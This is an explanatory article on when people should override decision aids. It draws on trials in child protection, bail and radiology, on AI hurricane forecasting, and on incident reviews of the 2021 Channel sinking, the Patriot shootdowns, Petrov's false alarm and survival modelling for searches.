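This trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not. It could not directly test whether workers with the tool did better than the tool alone, because state law requires investigations in some cases regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills therefore simulated a rule that investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They had to assume how much an investigation would have helped children whom workers had not investigated. Even under assumptions that favoured it, the rule did no better than workers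 with the tool unless investigations had implausibly large benefits. But the difference was not statistically significant, so the paper's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation is plausible but unproven.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a second randomised trial, covering 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors followed the score more closely than in the first. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer children were later reported for maltreatment. A score can therefore help whether or not workers act on it directly, although reports of maltreatment are a less independent measure than hospital visits.

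### Bail

Judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial have done much worse with their discretion. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large mid-Atlantic city. The software scored defendants on their risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended detaining about 16% of them. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

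A judge who releases more people than the software recommends may simply have a different threshold for release. To separate that from skill at prediction, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they asked how the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

That group includes people whom the judge detained, so we don't know how they would have behaved if released. The court assigned judges to cases almost at random within each shift, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants, and the researchers used this to fill the gap. Here is an invented example for defendants below a particular score.

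| | Share released | Released defendants who missed court or were arrested |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 70% | 14% |
| Middling judge | 80% | 16% |
| Lenient judge | 90% | 18% |
| Estimate if everyone were released | 100% | 20% |

The last row is extrapolated from the trend in the first three. It could be wrong if the trend changes, but the extrapolation doesn't have to extend far when some judges release nearly everyone. Without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether we assume the best or the worst about every detained defendant.

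The study found that overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the software, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests, or only arrests for violent crimes, so a focus on the most serious risks does not explain the judges' poor results.

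The judges had less information than the child-protection teams. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. The report included details that the software did not use, such as signs of mental illness, and the better judges apparently used them well. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

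The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to reliably identify the best 10% and give discretion only to them. Counting overrides would not help either, because the better and worse judges overrode the software about equally often and for similar defendants.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed. A recommendation can also affect a decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. This is consistent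 with judges accepting more risk when they expect less blame for a release that goes wrong because the software recommended it.

### Testing for private information

Someone can have useful private information and still make worse decisions than the aid, so researchers need to test for the information separately.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur et al., 2023) proposes a test of whether an expert can distinguish between cases that look the same to an algorithm. Suppose a hospital finds ten pairs of patients with matching records. In each pair, a doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two turned out to need treatment. If the doctor knows nothing beyond the records, swapping the two decisions within a pair should make no difference on average, and the doctor should choose the right patient in about five pairs. The chance of getting at least nine right by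 luck is about 1%, so a doctor who does that probably knows something that is not in the records.

The full test pairs cases that are as similar as possible, randomly swaps the expert's judgements within the pairs many times, and counts how often the shuffled judgements do as well as the real ones. If they rarely do, no algorithm using only the recorded data could reproduce everything the expert knows. Imperfect matches weaken this conclusion, because the expert may be reacting to a recorded difference between the two patients.

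Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors treating patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. They found strong evidence that the doctors' decisions to admit patients or send them home used information missing from a common risk score. But doctors can pass the test and still be less accurate overall than the score. For example, a doctor might notice that a patient looks pale, which the score doesn't include, but give too little weight to a blood test that the score weighs correctly. In that case, the hospital should add the doctor's observation to the score instead of letting the doctor replace it.

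The test can also mislead if the decision affects the recorded outcome. If "needed treatment" means "received treatment in hospital", admitted patients will seem to have needed treatment more often, and the doctor will seem to have known which patients needed it.

As a different check, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' own decisions from the information the software had. The better judges' actual decisions were better than the predicted ones, so whatever these judges added to the recorded facts was useful. The weaker judges' actual decisions were worse than the predicted ones, which suggests that what they added was mostly noise.

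### Combining advice with what the operator knows

Even experts who have useful information that an aid lacks may combine it badly with the aid's advice. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. With each X-ray, they saw an AI model's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray.

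The researchers had five specialists assess every patient and treated a disease as present if the average of the probabilities they gave was above 50%. The specialists could be wrong, but this avoided the problem of missing outcomes because they also assessed patients whom no doctor had followed up.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. They moved their estimates towards the AI's, which helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent but made things worse when it was unsure. Clinical history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, so they had useful information to contribute. A formula that combined their judgements with the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

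Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI's evidence only about 30% as much weight as their own, and they treated it as independent even though both came from the same X-ray. To see why the second mistake matters, suppose 20% of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance of disease. The AI estimates 40% based only on the same shadow, so the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 30%. Counting the AI's estimate as separate evidence at full weight would raise the radiologist's estimate to 53%. With the researchers' estimated weights, it rises to 38%. Telling this radiologist to trust the AI more would increase the error.

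The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it would be best to give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. That might be practical for X-rays, but it would be harder on an emergency call, where somebody has to talk to the caller anyway.

Other experiments had similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

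This is a demanding comparison. If a person alone is right 70% of the time, the AI alone 80% and the two together 77%, the study counts the combination as a loss, even though the person does considerably better with the AI. A hospital considering an aid for its doctors may care most about the rise from 70% to 77%, but one that could legally let the aid decide alone should care about the fall from 80% to 77%. The average also covers very different tasks. Combinations did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where the researchers work.

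People and AI can also work together without either making the final decision alone. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than doctors alone or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of error. Pooling the diagnoses uses the doctors' knowledge without requiring them to judge how much to trust the AI.

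### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricanes allow an unusually clean comparison between the official forecast and a model's prediction for the same storm, because the storm's path does not depend on which forecast people chose.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model is currently predicting storm tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reports that the model's track errors in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through 6 September 2026 were smaller, by as much as 30% at five days. The model also beat the official forecasts at most time ranges in 2025, so one lucky season is an unlikely explanation. It did only about as well as the official forecasts on storm strength, and an older method that combines several models did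 best.

The center's forecasters were due to evaluate the model in real time during the 2025 season, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025), and Google DeepMind (2026) names the center's experts among its collaborators. The forecasters therefore had the model's output available when they produced the official track. Copying the model's track every time would have given a smaller average error at five days, so their departures from the model made the five-day forecasts less accurate on average.

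But the forecasters could not know that this model would rank first. They had many others to consider, and this one was new in 2025. An average also doesn't show which departures from the model made the forecasts worse. Forecasters might lose accuracy over the open ocean and gain it near land, where more people are at risk. To find out, someone would have to check whether the forecasters' track or the model's was closer to the actual path when the two differed substantially.

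The less accurate forecast may also contain information that the better one lacks. If the model's forecast is 100 miles too far east and the forecasters' is 140 miles too far west, the midpoint is only 20 miles off. The season's averages can't show how often this happens, how accurate the forecasters would have been without the model, or whether the probabilities that accompany the forecasts are calibrated.

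Some of the difference is deliberate. A model's track can jump back and forth every 6 or 12 hours, while forecasters prefer to move theirs gradually until they are sure a shift is real. Lowry writes that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency, because officials have to decide on evacuations and a forecast that keeps changing is hard to use. If the jumps are mostly noise, waiting can make the forecast more accurate as well as steadier. But a forecaster who already expects to move the track another 50 miles east tomorrow is not publishing their best estimate today.

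Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the Hawaiian island of Kauai in September 2026, shows how accuracy and consistency can conflict. DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts jumped around, while the official forecast shifted steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center who compiled the figures, thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. For an island that needs several days to prepare, getting the right track sooner could matter more than a smaller average error.

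## What do incident reviews show?

Trials and audits measure how overrides turn out over many cases. Someone investigating a single disaster can trace who knew what and when, and where the information stopped being passed on.

On 24 November 2021, an inflatable boat carrying at least 33 people from France to England flooded and partly sank in the Channel. Two people survived. Four reviews have examined the British response. The US Coast Guard completed a peer review in July 2023 at HM Coastguard's request. That November, the UK government's Marine Accident Investigation Branch published its *Report on the investigation into the flooding and partial sinking* (2023). HM Coastguard's internal *Small Boat Review* existed in draft by May 2024, and the independent Cranston Inquiry (2026) reported in February 2026. None of the four had access to the French authorities' evidence. The reviews match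 on most facts about the British response but differ on whether it was reasonable to stop searching.

HM Coastguard had search-planning software called SARIS, but did no formal search planning for this boat. Nobody ran a probabilistic decision aid that night, so there was no output to override. The search mission coordinator had to do the software's work in his head while also answering the phone.

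### The night of the sinking

The boat left a beach near Dunkirk at about nine in the evening and began taking on a lot of water roughly three hours later. At 1.48 am, the coordinator at Dover answered a call from a 16-year-old on board. They spoke for about 20 minutes, and the coordinator believed this could be a real emergency. HM Coastguard named the case "Charlie".

At 2.27 am, HM Coastguard broadcast a Mayday relay, a radio message asking nearby ships to help. The closest government vessel, the French warship *Flamant*, was about 15 minutes away and did not respond. French police at first said the crew denied receiving the message, but recordings show the ship was using the same radio channel, according to The National's *Failures, mistakes and staffing cuts that led to deadliest English Channel crossing* (2026). The Cranston Inquiry concluded that many more people, and possibly all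 of them, would have lived if the *Flamant* had gone to the boat.

The *Valiant*, a UK Border Force cutter, was about 40 minutes away. While it was travelling, the French coastguard phoned Dover to pass on a report that the boat was sinking and people were in the water. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch estimates that the passengers entered the sea between 3.12 and 3.33 am. The *Valiant* reached the broadcast position at about 3.24, but the boat had probably drifted away by then.

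Over the next few hours, the cutter and a helicopter, R163, found three other boats, and the *Valiant* took 98 people on board. The coordinator came to believe that one of the three was Charlie. The *Valiant* ended its search at 6.46 am. Nobody in Britain looked for Charlie again before 12.57 pm, when HM Coastguard learned that a fishing vessel had found bodies in French waters.

### What the helicopter crew was looking for

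Nobody at HM Coastguard told R163's crew that a boat was sinking or that people might be in the water. The coordinator asked them to look for small boats around the Sandettie light vessel, an anchored ship used as a navigation mark. They could fly parallel lines or an expanding square, a path that winds outwards from a central point. He didn't specify the track spacing, the distance between neighbouring legs of the search. The crew chose an expanding square with a spacing of 0.7 nautical miles. The captain later told the Cranston Inquiry that knowing people were in the water "does change things".

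The international search manual recommends a spacing of 0.7 miles for boats six to ten metres long in the conditions that night, and the missing boat was about eight metres long. For a person in the water, who is much harder to see, the manual recommends a narrower spacing and a smaller search area. Visibility was so poor that R163's crew would probably have had to fly directly over people in the water to find them. Eight months earlier, HM Coastguard's parent agency, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, had published *Search Area Coverage* (2021), which lists a search unit's ability to detect the target as an important factor, particularly when visibility is limited.

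An aircraft's chance of detecting a target depends heavily on what the target is. If the aircraft flies lines a distance S apart with a sweep width of W, Koopman's formula gives a probability of detection of 1 − e^(−W/S). In an invented example, W is 0.7 miles for a small boat and 0.05 miles, or about 90 metres, for a person in the water.

| Same flying time, used two ways | Chance of detecting a boat in the area flown | Chance of detecting a person in the area flown |
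|---|---|---|
| Lines 0.7 miles apart over the whole area | 63% | 7% |
| Lines 0.1 miles apart over one-seventh of the area | Over 99% | 39% |

The crew could have gained from narrower line spacing only if somebody had used the boat's last known position and the tide to work out where to concentrate the search. If the people were equally likely to be anywhere in the area, searching one-seventh of it at that spacing would have a 39% / 7 chance of finding them, or just under 6%, which is slightly worse than 7%. But if half the probability lay in that seventh, the chance would be about 20%.

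Suppose that, before the helicopter's two-hour search, the coordinator thought Charlie's passengers were equally likely to be in the water in the search area or safe on another boat. If the helicopter crew had a 95% chance of seeing people in the water, finding no one would reduce the probability that the passengers were there from 50% to 5%. If the crew had a 63% chance, the probability would fall to 27%. If they had a 7% chance, the probability would barely change, falling to 48%.

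Nobody had calculated the probability of detection, so it was unclear which of these figures was closest. The Cranston Inquiry therefore concluded that it was unsafe to rely on the helicopter's and cutter's searches when deciding whether to end the case.

### Drift calculations made afterwards

HM Coastguard later used SARIS to check whether the helicopter R163 had searched the right place. The reviewers modelled a person drifting from a position sent by phone from the boat, allowing half a mile for error in that position and 30% for error in the drift. They repeated the calculation with computed and measured winds, and for two times during the search. They also worked backwards from where the fishing vessel had found the bodies. In every case, the predicted drift lay within the area R163 had searched. They concluded that the helicopter had probably flown over or near the boat or the people,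 and said it was unclear why the crew had not detected them.

The track spacing is a possible explanation. With lines 0.7 miles apart, a person could be 650 metres from the nearest one, at night and in poor visibility. The drift calculations support only the choice of where to search. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch similarly concluded that the helicopter searched an appropriate area, but in a pattern suited to finding small boats, not people in the water.

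The accident investigators also commissioned three independent drift studies, which show how uncertain such calculations are. One predicted a position about five kilometres from where the bodies were found, unless the boat had first travelled south for an hour at 2.5 knots. Another came within 1.7 kilometres when it modelled a person in the water and 0.6 kilometres when it modelled a life raft. The third came within 50 metres, but only with the best-fitting of several sets of assumptions. This shows that wind and tide could explain the drift, but not that a planner could have predicted it that accurately on the night.

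### Was it the same boat?

The first boat the *Valiant* reached was stopped about two miles from Charlie's last reported position, with 41 people on board. Charlie's caller had said 40 and the French coastguard had said 33, so boats carrying quite different numbers of people would have seemed to match. Nobody on the boat said they had called for help. Someone at Dover tried one of Charlie's phone numbers, but nobody answered.

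The written records identified this first boat as Charlie. But the Cranston Inquiry found that the coordinator had matched Charlie to the second boat the *Valiant* reached, and the first boat to a different case. He did not write this down or tell his colleagues during the shift, and nobody corrected the records. The Inquiry found an obvious conflict between what HM Coastguard knew about Charlie and what it learned about the second boat.

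The American reviewers called the match reasonable. They ran SAROPS from the last reported position, simulating a partly submerged boat and people in the water. The first boat lay in the high-probability area, 0.4 miles from the predicted line of drift at its closest point. The reviewers tested the boat named in the records, although the coordinator had a different one in mind. They also noted that Charlie might still have been missing, since nobody had identified the caller among the people rescued.

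Even for the right boat, the SAROPS simulation would have estimated how likely Charlie was to be in a particular place, whereas the coordinator needed to know how likely a boat found there was to be Charlie. The distinction would hardly have mattered if there had been only one boat in the strait, but the French coastguard had reported four in the same area.

Suppose the boat found is equally likely to be any of those four, so it has a 25% chance of being Charlie. If it is Charlie, it has a 90% chance of being in the predicted area. If it is one of the others, it still has a 60% chance of being there, because all four are crossing the same stretch of sea. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is Charlie is

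(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.6) = 33%

The location match adds only eight percentage points. It would add nothing if the other boats were as likely as Charlie to be in the area.

The meaning of the coordinator's other clues depended on whether he believed the distress call. In this invented calculation, the first column assumes the call was probably true, and the second assumes the caller was exaggerating.

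| Evidence, added in turn | Chance it is Charlie if the call was probably true | Chance it is Charlie if the caller exaggerated |
|---|---|---|
| One of four boats | 25% | 25% |
| It is in the predicted area | 33% | 33% |
| It has a similar number of people | 40% | 40% |
| It is afloat and not sinking | 27% | 40% |
| Nobody on board says they called | 21% | 32% |
| Charlie makes no more calls | 30% | 70% |

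The columns differ in only two places. If the call was true, finding a boat that isn't sinking counts against its being Charlie (0.5 for Charlie, 0.9 for another boat). If the caller exaggerated, a sound boat is expected, so the finding is neutral.

The lack of calls makes a bigger difference. Calls stop when a boat's passengers have been rescued, but also when they are in the sea with wet phones. If the distress was real, Charlie would quite likely have gone silent even if it was still missing (a 60% chance in the example), so the silence is weak evidence of rescue. If the distress was exaggerated, Charlie would probably have kept calling while it was missing (the chance of silence is only 20%), so the silence is strong evidence that the *Valiant* had found it.

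The clues overlap and the figures are guesses, so the 70% isn't an estimate of what the coordinator believed. But even at 70%, there would have been a 30% chance that more than 30 people were still in the water, which is far too high to justify ending the search.

### The belief that callers exaggerated

HM Coastguard staff had reason to expect callers to exaggerate. Smugglers advised passengers to claim severe distress once they reached British waters, and rescuers often found boats in much better condition than callers had described. According to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, hearing such calls repeatedly may have led staff to expect less danger than callers reported.

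Rescuers' experience also came mainly from boats they had reached, which were usually still afloat. This would have made exaggeration seem more common than it was. Even if only one in 50 reports of sinking was true, a 2% chance that 33 people are drowning would justify a full response.

HM Coastguard's system for classifying emergencies didn't help staff choose between small boats, because it put all of them in the most serious category, "distress". A sinking boat was classified the same way as one that was merely overcrowded. When the *Valiant* and R163 came across other boats, those became the priority too.

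The reviews disagree about how much the belief mattered. HM Coastguard's review found no evidence of normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will go as usual, and noted that Charlie, unlike most cases, received a Mayday relay and a helicopter. But it also lists staff members' knowledge of exaggeration among the influences on their decisions that night. The American reviewers thought that false reports had allowed normalcy bias to develop.

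The Cranston Inquiry's account is more convincing because it explains both the strong early response and the early end to the search. The coordinator took the emergency seriously at first. By the time the *Valiant* found the second boat, he no longer believed what he had heard about Charlie's distress. When the calls stopped and nobody found a sinking boat, he did not seriously consider that the passengers might already be in the sea.

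### Staffing and the missing review

Dover was supposed to have three operational staff for search and rescue. That night, only the coordinator was fully qualified. Of his two colleagues, one was partly qualified and the other was a trainee who was not yet supposed to do operational work but did some anyway. The coordinator worked a 12-hour shift without a break. The American reviewers thought Dover had its recommended staff, but both the Marine Accident Investigation Branch and the Cranston Inquiry found it was understaffed.

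HM Coastguard had 35 people on duty across the country, against a recommended 22, and some of them helped Dover remotely. But they couldn't operate the mobile phone on which Dover received positions by WhatsApp. The phone was not connected to the main system, so somebody had to keep checking it. The boat's last position arrived at 2.21 am, but nobody saw it until 3.28, after the *Valiant* had reached the older position. Staff also missed calls from the boat. By the end of the day they had created 99 incident records, although Border Force counted only 27 boats.

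A more senior officer, the maritime tactical commander, was supposed to review the coordinator's decisions, but the review never took place. HM Coastguard wanted two of these commanders on duty that night but had only one, who was on a meal break for most of R163's search. At 10.48 am, a tactical commander recorded that the *Valiant* had rescued 41 people from Charlie. Staff closed the case at 3.21 pm, more than two hours after HM Coastguard had heard about the bodies.

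A senior officer who checked only the records would have checked the wrong boat. Asking the coordinator which boat he thought was Charlie, and why, would have revealed the contradiction immediately. The American reviewers recommended that staff close a case only when somebody has confirmed that the emergency is over. Otherwise, staff should treat it as a suspension, which someone more senior than the coordinator should approve. The reviewers admitted that a suspension would probably have ended this search too, but it would have required somebody to consider whether Charlie was still missing.

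### How long people stayed alive

Michael Tipton, the Cranston Inquiry's expert on survival, concluded that most of the passengers were probably still alive when the *Valiant* arrived at 3.24 am. Many held on to the remains of the boat until the cold made them too weak, and then drowned. Some probably lived until sunrise, at around 7 am, and a smaller number until the early afternoon. Issa Mohamed Omar, one of the two survivors, independently recalled that about ten people were alive in the morning.

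The water was about 13°C, and the international manual gives about 20 hours as the realistic upper limit for survival at that temperature. Under its own approach, HM Coastguard would therefore have kept searching throughout the day. Searchers would have had daylight and good enough visibility, and R163's crew found bodies from the air that afternoon. The Cranston Inquiry concluded that an adequate search during the day would have saved more lives.

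R163 was not available that morning because it had used up its flying hours overnight, so HM Coastguard would have needed another aircraft or more vessels. The coordinator had decided against sending a lifeboat during the night, partly because he expected a busy day and wanted to keep boats in reserve. That was a reasonable concern, but staff could have weighed it against Charlie's needs only if they knew Charlie was still missing.

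### What the government changed

The government's interim response, the Department for Transport's *Cranston Inquiry Report* (July 2026), accepted 15 of the Inquiry's 18 recommendations in full. Ministers are waiting for a review of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency before deciding on the other three, which concern legislation on HM Coastguard's role, independent inspection of its work, and whether it should take over the vessels used for rescues in the Channel.

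Many of the changes came well before the response. Dover had 24 extra staff by May 2022, and each shift now has two team leaders, one dedicated to small boats. Staff give every caller a unique code and try to match it to a boat when rescuers reach one. A system introduced in 2022 can obtain a phone's position, translate messages and receive video. All operations staff were trained on normalcy bias in April 2024, and the topic is due to become part of their annual training.

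The codes and extra staff address the mistaken match more directly than the training does, because a coordinator who knows about normalcy bias still needs a way to tell one boat from another. The Department for Transport says that regular performance reviews ensure the training works, but it gives no results from them.

None of the 18 recommendations specifically requires a coordinator to calculate the probability of detection before ending a search. HM Coastguard has introduced a new planning system, THEMIS, and new procedures for closing small-boat cases. These could prevent the same mistake if staff have time to use them and tell search crews what to look for.

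### John Aldridge: new evidence as an input

In the early hours of 24 July 2013, John Aldridge, a lobster fisherman, fell from his boat off Montauk, New York, while his two crewmates slept. They had last seen him the previous evening and raised the alarm soon after 6 am, so he could have fallen at almost any point during a journey of about nine hours. The US Coast Guard used SAROPS to plan the search, which at first had to cover a long stretch of sea.

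Aldridge's fishing partner, Anthony Sosinski, looked around the boat for clues. The handle of a heavy cooler had snapped off, and Aldridge had begun preparing the tanks for the catch, a job he normally did later in the trip. Sosinski concluded that Aldridge had probably fallen much further south than the planners had first assumed. The planners changed the inputs and moved the search, and a helicopter crew found Aldridge alive that afternoon after about 12 hours in the water.

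In an invented example, searchers have enough effort for a 39% probability of detection when they spread it over all nine hours of the route. If such a clue narrows the time of the fall to three of those hours, they can put three times as much effort into each mile, and the probability of detection rises to 78%. In the actual search, the planners only had to correct SAROPS's assumption about when the man fell.

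### Patriot: crews who believed the warning

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

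A British board of inquiry found several causes of the first shooting. The Tornado probably wasn't transmitting the coded reply that identifies a friendly aircraft. The software defined a radar-homing missile very broadly, based on types found around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The battery wasn't connected to the wider command network, so its crew couldn't easily check what other radars showed. Their training had also focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

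The crews deferred to the software, but they had little evidence to challenge it with. They did know that many friendly aircraft were flying. A later US Defense Science Board task force counted about 41,000 allied flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. If the software misidentified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would give about four false warnings for every nine real ones. A crew that understood this would treat a warning as serious but far from certain. They would still need something they could check within the next minute, because a missile crew that waits too long may be killed.

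### Petrov: an officer who did not

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at an early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. The satellite system reported the launch of one American nuclear missile and then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

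Petrov expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, but the system showed only five. He also knew that the system was new and had doubts about it. Ground radar had not confirmed a launch, but this was weak evidence at first because missiles would take time to come within range. The small number of missiles was stronger evidence of a false alarm. Suppose the system's warning justified a 98% probability of attack, but a real attack was 50 times less likely than a false alarm to show only five missiles. The odds of an attack would then fall from 49 to 1 to about even. Petrov later described his confidence as roughly 50–50.

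His reasoning could have been wrong, since an enemy might have begun with a small strike against Soviet leaders. But he used a fact about how people fight wars that the satellites could not detect. The relevant knowledge differed considerably across the four cases, as did what people did with it.

| Case | What the software produced | What people knew beyond it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
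| Channel, 2021 | Nothing, because nobody ran a search plan | Passengers had reported sinking, and nobody had identified the caller | Did not tell the searchers about the sinking, then stopped looking |
| Aldridge, 2013 | A map covering a long journey | Signs on the boat of when he fell | Changed the inputs and moved the search |
| Patriot, 2003 | A warning of an incoming missile | Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles | Fired |
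| Petrov, 1983 | A highly reliable warning of five missiles | A real attack would probably be much larger | Reported a false alarm |

### Hindsight and the cases nobody reviews

Reviewers know the outcome of an incident, which can bias how they judge the decisions that led to it. In his statement closing the Cranston Inquiry, its chair, Sir Ross Cranston, said that he had been mindful of this danger and had judged people's failings by what they knew and the resources they had. He concluded that the underlying causes were systemic, even where individuals had made mistakes. This approach is sensible, but no reviewer can fully forget that people died. A stronger test would be to give experienced coordinators the case file as it stood at 6.46 am, mixed with files from other nights, and ask them which cases they would close.

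The reasons people remember a case can also distort the lessons they draw from it. Petrov is famous because he rejected a false warning. The nine times Patriot crews fired at real ballistic missiles get much less attention than the two times they killed friendly aircrew. Someone who knew only the famous cases would think that operators should usually reject warnings.

The same gap makes it hard to judge the coordinator's reasoning in the Channel. Suppose, with invented figures, that coordinators had closed 200 earlier cases because they found a boat in about the right place with about the right number of people, and they were correct in 199. No inquiry would have examined those 199. They would make the coordinator's confidence easier to understand, but they would not settle whether the practice was safe, because the one mistake could kill 30 people. To settle that, investigators would have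 to weigh the lives at risk against the resources needed for 200 further checks or searches. They would also need to know why staff had closed each case, and according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, many of that day's records give little or no explanation.

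## When should a search be stopped?

In the Channel, the search ended because the coordinator believed that rescuers had found the boat. More often, a coastguard stops looking for someone it knows is still missing. *Probability of Survival Decision Aid (PSDA)* (Xu, Amin and Santee, 2008) reports that the US Coast Guard was at the time searching nearly 3,000 times a year for people in the water or adrift on rafts and other emergency craft, and that it suspended about 750 of those searches without finding the person. The decision to stop depends on the chance that the person is still alive and the chance that another flight, or sortie, would find them.

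### Multiplying the two chances

If a man adrift has a 40% chance of being alive and the next sortie has a 10% chance of finding him, the sortie has a 4% chance of finding him alive, as long as the two are independent. Both chances usually fall with time. The cold weakens him, and the area where he could have drifted grows, so the same amount of flying covers a smaller share of it.

Eugene Wissler, an expert on models of body temperature, worked out how fast the product can fall in a note included in *Recommendations for the U.S. Coast Guard Survival Prediction Tool* (Turner, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2009). He assumed that the area grows with the square of the time since the accident, so that after t hours, an hour of searching has a 4.4/t² chance of finding the person. He also assumed that the chance of being alive falls exponentially and reaches 5% at the "expected survival time". If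 that time is 20 hours, his formulas give these figures:

| Hours since the accident | Chance that an hour's search finds the person | Chance the person is alive | Chance of finding the person alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17.6% | 47% | 8.3% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 22% | 1.0% |
| 15 | 2.0% | 11% | 0.2% |

Wissler concluded that a prolonged search is futile, though he admitted that his analysis was approximate and probably had little practical value. The result depends heavily on the shape of the survival curve. On his exponential curve, half the people are dead within five hours, which most planners would not expect from an expected survival time of 20 hours. If everyone instead lived for exactly 20 hours, the chance of finding someone alive at hour 15 would be 2%, nearly ten times as high as on the exponential curve. Wissler treats these two cases as extremes, with the truth somewhere between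 them.

Multiplying the two chances can also mislead when both depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose a planner thinks a man is equally likely to be in either of two situations. In both rows of this invented table, his average chance of being alive is 50% and the sortie's average chance of finding him is 22.5%, so multiplying the averages gives 11%.

| Where he might be | Chance he is alive | Chance the sortie finds him | True chance of finding him alive |
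|---|---|---|---|
| On a raft, or in the water | 90% or 10% | 40% or 5% | 18% |
| On an island nobody is searching, or in the water | 90% or 10% | 0% or 45% | 2% |

A raft keeps a man alive and also makes him easier to see, so the simple product is too low. In the island case, the simple product is far too high because he is most likely to be alive where no aircraft is searching. The planner can avoid both errors by multiplying within each scenario and then adding the results.

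A failed search can be evidence that a missing person is dead, because a living person can wave or fire a flare and so is easier to spot. If a crew had a 60% chance of seeing a living man and a 20% chance of seeing a body, finding nothing would lower the chance that he is alive from 50% to 33%.

### What a survival model calculates

The Probability of Survival Decision Aid (PSDA) estimates how long cold or thirst would take to kill someone. The US Army Research Institute of Environmental Medicine (USARIEM) built it and says the Coast Guard has made its use mandatory. The model represents the body as six cylinders (head, torso, arms, hands, legs and feet), each with a core and layers of muscle, fat, skin and clothing. The user enters the weather, the water temperature, and the person's build, clothing and depth of immersion. The program then calculates how much heat the person produces by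 shivering and how much they lose.

In the 2008 version, the predicted survival time was how long the body's core took to cool to 30°C. The program also gave a "functional time", when the core reached 34°C and the person could no longer do anything useful to save themselves. For people on rafts in warm weather, the limit was usually dehydration, which the model treated as fatal once a person had lost 20% of their body weight in water.

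Clothing can affect predicted survival time more than build does. Xu and colleagues predicted that a man of average height and weight in rough water at 7°C would survive 7.5 hours in a swimming costume and 25.1 hours in a well-insulated dry suit. Varying the build of the man in the swimming costume from very lean to very fat changed the prediction only from 5.3 to 8.5 hours. A planner who doesn't know what the missing person was wearing should therefore run the model for several outfits.

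The model assumes that the person survived the initial shock of cold water, was not badly injured and did not drown. A prediction of 30 hours therefore means that the cold would probably take about 30 hours to kill them, not that they are probably alive at hour 29. To estimate the chance that someone is alive, a planner also has to allow for the people who die in the first few minutes.

Xu and colleagues checked the predictions against ten accident victims whose height and weight they knew. The table gives the recorded hours, with the predicted hours in brackets.

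| Accident | People who died | People rescued alive |
|---|---|---|
| Guaymas, Mexico, 17°C water | 14 (13.1), 12 (17.0), 11 (13.0), 9 (11.4) | 38 (41.2) |
| New Zealand, 16°C | None | 75 (81.3) |
| Northern California, 14.4°C | None | 9.7 (19) |
| Chamberlain Lake, Maine, 10°C | 1 (5.0), 1–2 (4.2) | About 2 (12.4) |

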